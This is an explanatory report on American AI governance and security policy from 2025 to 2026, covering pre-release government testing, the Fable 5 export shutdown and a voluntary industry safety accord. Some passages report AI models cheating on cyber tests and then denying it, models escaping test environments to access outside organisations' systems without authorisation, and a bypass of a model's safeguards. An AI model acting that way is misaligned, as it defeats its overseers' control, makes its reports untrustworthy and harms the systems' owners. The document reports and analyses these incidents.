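# The role of the United States in AI governance and global security over the coming decade

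## The American bodies and powers that bear on AI development

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance means the laws, contracts, technical standards, international agreements and informal pressures through which people steer the development and use of AI. The United States has more influence over it than any other country, mainly because most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American, which gives American officials legal and informal power over them.

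OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google, Meta and Nvidia have theirs a short drive to the south. Nvidia is the leading designer of the chips on which developers train AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies, which rent out computing power from their data centres. In September 2026, President Donald Trump published a voluntary safety accord signed by him and leaders from six American technology companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

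This concentration is incomplete. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, has its head office in London. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train capable models, and American officials have no direct authority over them.

No single American agency is in charge of AI, and no federal body has the power to license a new model before its developer releases it. Authority is spread across offices that Congress mostly created for other purposes, and much of the argument over American AI policy is about which of them should lead and with what legal tools.

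### Frontier models, compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies one year may not qualify the next. Companies that train frontier models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI. They often count it in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. Regulators take an interest in compute because it is easier to find than software. Advanced chips are physical goods that only a few firms design, and a very large data centre is hard to hide.

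Training a model produces a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some companies keep the weights private and sell access, so they can later change the model or cut off a customer. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it and strip out its safeguards. The publisher can't take it back, so any government action on such a model has to come mostly before publication.

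### Who holds authority

The president directs the executive branch, often through executive orders, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines as directives to officials within that branch to take or stop some action. Several White House advisers deal with AI, including the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director. In October 2026 Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as ABC News reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The force's job is to coordinate, and legal powers stay with the agencies its members run. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can sue a company that deceives consumers.

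Congress can write a general rule for every AI company in the country, which no president can do alone. It also sets each agency's budget, and its committees can demand explanations. Members have introduced bills to require safety reviews of frontier models.

Two very different offices in the Department of Commerce affect AI development. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls and can stop a shipment of chips. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on standards, and its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) describes its AI work as research, testing, guidelines and standards. NIST has scientists and a good reputation, but it cannot order a company to do anything.

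The federal centre for testing AI models is part of NIST. It began under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Companies work with it by agreement. For example, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, a firm that builds tests for AI systems, joined the centre in a research partnership in 2025 and released 600 chemistry questions in October 2026. The questions, on a subject the government chose, test how much a model helps a novice with knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses.

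CAISSI is very small for what people expect of it. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the centre got a new director, who lost the job within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has filled in since then. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed. Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics see a threat to the centre's independence, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more money. The centre still publishes on method. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*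 (2026), NIST asked for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. The Associated Press story compares the centre's work with car safety, where federal staff crash the cars, publish the results and then set binding national standards. CAISSI has no power to set binding standards.

The Department of War, or Pentagon, matters chiefly as a customer. (Its legal name is still the Department of Defense, since Congress has not acted on the new name, as the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*.) It also contains the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence, breaks codes and protects sensitive government systems. Since June 2026 the NSA's director has also been responsible for deciding which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to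 make them "covered frontier models". That judgement therefore belongs to an intelligence service that works in secret rather than to the civilian testing centre at NIST.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks. It can issue Binding Operational Directives, which only other federal agencies must follow. It offers tools and advice to hospitals, banks and water companies.

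The Department of Energy is the one civilian department with large scientific computing resources. It runs the national laboratories, several of which design nuclear weapons. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the department to combine the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single AI research platform, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). This gives the government some capacity to use AI without asking a frontier lab, but the mission is for scientific discovery and has no supervisory role.

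Courts can block actions by an agency or the president that go beyond what the law allows, but only after someone sues, so this check depends partly on companies' willingness to sue their own government. States can pass laws that bind companies doing business within their borders, and California's laws matter particularly because so many of the labs are there. A federal statute can override a state law (known as preemption), but an executive order alone cannot.

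### The legal tools

| Power | How it works | Does it bind a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes a law and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each house overrides a veto | Yes |
| Export controls | Commerce requires a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers | Yes, with fines and prison terms for violations |
| Defense Production Act | A 1950 law lets the president direct private companies to give priority to national defence needs | Yes, within the limits of the act |
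| Secrecy law | Officials classify government information, and can order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret | Only a company that holds such information or receives such an order |
| Spending and procurement | Agencies attach conditions to contracts and grants | Only a company that wants the money |
| Executive order | The president instructs federal agencies | Not directly |
| Persuasion | Officials ask, invite, praise or criticise | No |

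Secrecy law has limited reach into private AI research. A laboratory's discovery does not become secret just because officials find it alarming. The main exception is information about nuclear weapons design, which American law treats as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who worked it out, but there is no equivalent rule for AI.

The powers in the lower rows of the table have more force than the last column implies, because a company can feel bound by a request. Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order behind the government's plans to test some models before release, expressly rules out any mandatory licence, and a developer that declines to take part faces no penalty. Levi and colleagues nonetheless warned that such a developer may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to federal cybersecurity resources. Another law firm, McDermott, wrote in *New executive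 order shifts US AI policy toward national security* that taking part could in time become a "standard of care", the level of caution that a court expects of a responsible company when someone sues it for negligence. Voluntary testing would then have become something like a federal rule without a vote.

Procurement also relies on voluntary compliance, but the incentive is money rather than goodwill. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models (AI systems that produce text) that meet "unbiased AI principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Companies have to comply only if they want federal customers, but a company that would rather not maintain two versions of its model may give everyone the federal one. Agencies can also use purchasing power to punish a company through a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's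 products on security grounds.

The present administration says openly that it prefers the voluntary arrangements at the bottom of the table. At the launch of the September 2026 accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning, and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it.

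Most executive orders bind nobody outside the government. But a president can also use an order to invoke a power that Congress has already granted by statute, and private companies must then comply. The clearest example in AI is an order that is no longer in force.

### Policy from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their systems before release. On 30 October of that year, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Most of the order gave instructions to agencies, but one part used the Defense Production Act to impose a reporting requirement on companies. Any company using more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Companies did not need permission to train, but this requirement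 was still the closest the federal government had come to a binding rule for frontier models.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Commerce had not yet finished a rule that would have required the companies to report regularly. The testing centre continued under new names. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and, according to the copy in the legal database CounselStack, gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

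*Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan* came out in July 2025. McDermott summarizes its three pillars as faster innovation, more infrastructure for AI, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. One stated goal was to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan has no legal force of its own. It sets out the president's priorities for agencies, which take effect through orders, rules and budgets. Trump signed three executive orders at the same time. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* lists their subjects as exports of American AI, ideological bias in the government's own AI tools, and data infrastructure. A further order in December 2025 targeted state AI laws, creating a task force to challenge them in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds.

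Until June 2026 the administration had treated regulation as the main danger, but that month it began to treat the models as a danger too. The opening section of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" but also warns that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". McDermott called the order "a notable evolution", which seems about right. The administration did not retract its objections to regulation, but it gave security agencies a new role in the release of new models. The size of that role was hard for outsiders to judge. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

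On 29 September 2026, the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and then held a poll on social media. Stanciuc reported that 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence", and that the order mentions no other consultation.

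The order changes a word without changing the law. As the lawyer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*, "super intelligence" for now covers exactly what federal statute already defines as AI. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, such as an email spam filter. Existing regulations and contracts keep their wording. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition that Congress could enact.

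Within the AI industry, "superintelligence" has long meant a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, but a federal agency uses the word in a sense that includes spam filters. The two meanings now conflict in public debate. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence in the first week of December, his proposal was aimed at future systems that would surpass human abilities, but it would cover spam filters under the agency's usage.

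The spread of the new name is a fair measure of an executive order's reach. It spread quickly inside the federal government. NIST had updated its topic page by the next day, and a NASA explainer from 2024 is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). But compliance is uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, yet half of the 12 projects on one of its lists had "AI" in their names. The order has no force outside the executive branch. Governor Gavin Newsom of California told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" regardless of the federal term. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, expects Congress to use "artificial intelligence" too from 2027, except when members mean a frontier model that really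 is close to superintelligence.

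## Government testing of models before release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos model prompted Executive Order 14409. The model, announced in April 2026, was exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. That skill can help defenders repair flaws or help attackers break in, so it matters who gets such a model first. Anthropic gave an early version, Mythos Preview, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies through a programme called Project Glasswing.

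Federal agencies had no orderly way to join that group. CISA, which defends the government's civilian networks, got full access only around the second week of June and still had no clear guidance from the White House, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Later that month, a US official disclosed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. It found them during a red-team exercise, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

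### From 90 days to 30

Officials already had voluntary testing agreements to build on. NIST's testing centre, then called CAISI, signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, adding to its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). But the White House had no clear legal authority to make testing compulsory. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, discussed this lack of authority with Lawfare in May, along with a proposal for a voluntary scheme in which the centre would "kick the tires" of new models.

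An early draft of the order gave the government 90 days with a new model, but the White House called it off on 21 May. Officials were fighting over how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be, which delayed the order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra ten weeks after it previewed the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6, in late June, so a 90-day hold would have lasted longer than the gap between the two.

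### What section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the White House's published order required the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) to design the testing scheme within 60 days. They had to consult NIST, but its civilian scientists did not get a lead role.

The departments had to develop a classified set of tests to measure how well a model can hack, and to choose a threshold score. A model that passes the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials.

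A developer that chooses to take part can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access under rules that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against insider leaks. The developer and the government also choose together which "trusted partners" will get the model early.

The government's access lasts for up to 30 days before the date when the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so a developer could give the government its full 30 days, spend another two months with trusted partners, and still comply. Many news reports are unclear about this. Fortune (2026), for instance, wrote of 30 days before "broader release", which sounds like a limit on how long the public may have to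 wait.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner, though section 2 suggests whom officials had in mind. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Early access is meant to give defenders a head start, so that a bank's security staff, for example, can use a model to find and fix flaws in the few weeks before criminals get it.

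Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says this ended talk in Washington of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs before companies can sell them. It also points out that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is exactly what a mandatory regime would need.

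The clause covers only what "this section" authorises, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. The government could therefore still restrict a model by other means, and it did so ten days later.

### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In early June, Anthropic launched a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had safeguards against dangerous requests. Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders, was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, Anthropic said at the launch. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the models before release. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many different requests.

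Then researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office in the Commerce Department, ordered Anthropic to cut off both versions for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both versions for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) gives the fullest account.

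A White House official told Politico that the administration had used export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. Anthropic answered that other models on the market could already do what the Amazon researchers had shown, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Officials disclosed no specific threat, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

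In late June, the government let selected organisations use Mythos again (Moon, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Commerce was lifting the controls on both versions. Fable 5 became available again that day, after 19 days. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved American organisations.

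The episode suggests that testing before release is not enough. Government testers had already examined Fable 5, but the problem that alarmed officials surfaced only after the launch, in another company's research. The testers may have done their job properly, since a model can resist every universal jailbreak they try and still have a narrower weakness.

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

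OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But the model stayed below the "critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety policy. It found bugs in Chromium and Firefox but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The government evidently applied a lower threshold than OpenAI's highest one.

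On 26 June OpenAI gave around 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but argued that it should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The public therefore waited at least twelve days, all in the trusted-partner phase, which the order's 30-day limit doesn't cover.

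Commentators with very different politics concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, described the order as a "de facto involuntary" approval regime. In August, the progressive Center for American Progress made the case at more length, conceding that no single step had created a licence but arguing that the shutdown of Fable 5 was an implicit threat to every other lab.

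OpenAI described its own limits as voluntary, and it did receive a request rather than an order. But it agreed two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's product offline.

In one respect the companies are worse off than they would be under a licensing system, because an applicant for a licence can normally read the standard, expect a decision and appeal against it. The Atlantic Council proposed a law that would give companies some of these protections. The government would have to publish its criteria for restricting a released model, and send Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours of acting. An emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. Some bills now in Congress go further, including one that would require approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes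 that bill as in effect formalising the administration's current approach.

### The unpublished framework

The White House confirmed on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials briefed a wider group of companies on the framework, with Nvidia staff present, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that there were no plans to publish it.

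The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents a lab from sharing a model with a foreign government. The last question matters to Britain because its institute tested Fable 5 before the launch.

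Secrecy is also a commercial problem, because the companies that have read the rules can plan around them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) complains that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the text published. Nolan (2026) reported similar worries that Washington was quietly deciding who gets a head start. Developers of open-weight models arguably most need to know the rules, since they can't take a model back after publishing it.

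Outsiders cannot easily tell which models have gone through the framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. That looks like the sequence in section 3, but OpenAI had its own reasons for caution. Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking, and the company had already slowed parts of its development to strengthen safeguards after other models broke out of a test environment in July.

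Anthropic's next major release had no documented government delay. On 9 November, the company made Fable 5.2 available to all users and let organisations apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic had agreed in July to coordinate with the government on future models, so officials probably saw this one early. The documented cases of government delay, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, both predate the framework. The lack of documented delays since August could mean that the process has become smoother or that delays have become harder to see.

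### What happened to the testing centre

CAISI had been the government's main tester of frontier models and used to publish some of its findings. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

In June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal broke the story. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* presented the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the models and how much the public sees. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the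 national cyber director, among the officials responsible. It also reports that the centre published more than 40 evaluations. Other reports give 40 as the number completed, which is more plausible because the centre did much of its testing privately under its agreements with the labs.

The instruction explains the silence that members of Congress began asking about in August. It also left the centre with the testing agreements and a public record of evaluating models, but the NSA, not the centre, decides which models count.

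The centre can still publish tests, as opposed to its pre-release reviews of particular models. In October, it and Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions. Of the about 30 models tested, the best answered about 67% of the questions correctly. That score alone isn't enough to judge how dangerous the model is. To measure uplift, a tester has to compare what novices achieve with and without the model, and a novice may get stuck in the laboratory on something that no written question covers.

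DualChem also points to a gap in the June order. The classified benchmark measures only hacking, so no level of skill in chemistry would make a system a covered frontier model. A lab whose model could help someone make a chemical weapon would have no reason under the order to show it to the government before release, though it might still do so under a testing agreement with NIST's centre.

### The NSA's double role and the case for secrecy

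The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects mainly that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

The wording of the order mostly supports this. Three departments share the work on the benchmark, so the NSA does not write it alone. But the order assigns "such a determination" to the director right after the passage about the threshold, so the natural reading is that the director sets the threshold as well as deciding individual cases. Everyone the director must consult works for the same president. Under Section 5, the order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

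The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, which include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure facilities and staff who know the subject, and they don't depend on money from AI labs. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation acknowledges that adding an assessor takes time and money.

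A bigger weakness is that the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, also sponsors these centres. They would probably catch a technical error, but would find it harder to resist pressure from senior officials for a particular answer.

The other half of the remedy, which seems easier to defend, is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. At present, outsiders can't check why one bank gets a powerful model early and a rival doesn't. The Center for American Progress described a hypothetical in which the government secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and rejects its Democratic counterpart. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but published criteria would make it much harder to do unnoticed.

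There are serious reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A lab that knew the exact tasks could train its model to score just under the threshold. Some tasks may involve real flaws that nobody has patched. After Mythos found weaknesses in classified systems, a detailed public report would have been valuable to foreign intelligence services.

But these arguments apply to test questions and raw results, not to who qualifies as a trusted partner or what confidentiality rules bind the officials who handle a company's model. The order already lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the labs with the strongest motive to game the test may learn more about it than anyone else. The Atlantic Council sensibly suggested that some technical details could stay classified while the criteria that expose a company to restrictions would be public.

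Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government tester can publish findings about hacking. In July 2026 it reported on five frontier models it had tested on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Customers and other governments can use a finding like that, and an attacker gains little from it. The comparison is limited because the institute's results don't decide which models go through an American review or who gets them early, so a lab has less to gain from gaming its tests.

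## The White House accord and self-regulation by AI companies

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their own models had reached computer systems outside the tests they were running in. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, as Mascellino recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). One OpenAI disclosure involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nextgov, the outlet for which Robles covered the accord, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and had tried to hack an Education Department website. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools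 such as a web browser.)

These accounts describe unauthorised access rather than stolen money or broken services. The Census Bureau and the SEC also publish much of their data, so reading it isn't necessarily a breach. But these models got out during testing, when a developer has more control over a model than at any later time.

The companies disclosed the incidents piecemeal. Meta's report came in early August, after the first reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic was still reporting new cases in September. The most damaging detail came from the New York Times, which reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

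After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September with a warning about the threat to humanity, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and pushback from Trump. A company that slowed down alone would have lost ground to its rivals, so the leaders' proposals relied on joint action and, to some extent, on government regulation. The joint agreement that followed two weeks later included neither regulation nor a slowdown.

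### The four layers

Trump and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It consists of one page of text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and one page of signatures. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the commitments at length. Each company promised four layers of control:

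1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and have to stop models from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
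4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company deals with the issues they raise.

Banks have used a similar arrangement for years, with each layer there to catch what the previous one misses. The accord covers more than the June order on testing before release, which covers only hacking. The fourth layer also responds to the kind of failure The New York Times described, because staff would have somebody else to tell if executives ignored their warnings. How much that helps depends on the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee management.

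The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it does not commit anyone to doing so.

### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no penalties. It also doesn't require any government agency to review the audits or any company to publish them, so a company could keep a damning report within its board committee.

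The third layer also limits the auditor to assessing whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A weak control that works as designed would therefore pass. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, raises a similar objection in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), arguing that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

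The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was judging, or agree a scope that left out the biggest risks. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the point still holds. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their conflicts of interest and methods, and independent checks on their work.

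An auditor would also need access to test logs and internal incident reports that outsiders never see, and would have to find out who had received warnings and what they did about them. The 2026 incidents happened during testing, so an audit of the finished product alone would probably have missed them. Under the accord, the company paying for the audit negotiates the auditor's access.

### The arguments for and against

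Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Both remarks, which Basu reports, reflect a belief that the developers are the right people to ensure safety.

There are decent reasons to favour the accord. It was signed about two weeks after the industry leaders called for a slowdown, far faster than Congress normally passes a law. The companies know their models better than any official does, and the federal testing centre is very small. The accord doesn't make American labs wait while Chinese competitors catch up, which matters to a White House that doesn't want to lose its lead. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute,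 calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

However, these are better arguments for light rules than for no enforcement. Banks understand their own trades better than government examiners do, but the examiners still find problems. Concern about China is a good reason to oppose a long compulsory pause, but publishing an audit summary would barely delay a lab.

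Amodei signed the accord and told reporters that it was only "a start". He sounded warmer at the White House table. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that he said "we can win safely" if everyone worked with the president. The remarks are compatible, since a company that wants binding rules can still prefer a voluntary accord to nothing. But Sacks treated the accord as settling the matter, and a government that agrees with him has little reason to go further.

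The companies are also under heavy financial pressure. Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. An auditor is to report problems to the same directors who are responsible for these plans.

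Even willing rivals find it hard to check each other. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. They did not reach an agreement, even though the tests would have been much smaller than a full audit and both companies' leaders say publicly that they are worried.

### How companies kept earlier promises

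The accord follows a precedent set in July 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven American companies, as Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) reported. Nine more companies joined later. The eight commitments included testing by outsiders, protection of model weights, public reports on what models can do, and ways to mark AI-generated content. Of the accord's six signatories, only xAI had not made the 2023 commitments.

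In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies against it, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The study's scores show how little an outsider could confirm two years after companies made the 2023 commitments, even though those commitments included public reporting. A company that scored zero may still have acted. For example, it may guard its weights well but not disclose how, for fear of helping thieves. The accord has no equivalent duty to publish, so a similar study of it would have less evidence to use.

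Companies did somewhat better on a promise that required a specific document. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the testing organisation METR, counted twelve companies that had published such policies, including all six of the accord's signatories. Checking whether a company follows its policy is much harder than checking whether it has published one. The outside auditor is supposed to check compliance, which makes the accord's third layer its most useful addition and the lack of rules for auditors its most serious flaw.

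### A self-regulatory organisation

Trump administration officials have considered a stronger approach, in which an industry body would write and enforce rules for its members under government supervision. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that they circulated a draft order for such a body, known as a self-regulatory organisation, to cover companies that produce state-of-the-art AI models. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that oversees American stockbrokers and is funded mainly by the fees they pay.

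| | The accord | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies that choose to sign | Nearly every broker that deals with the public, by law |
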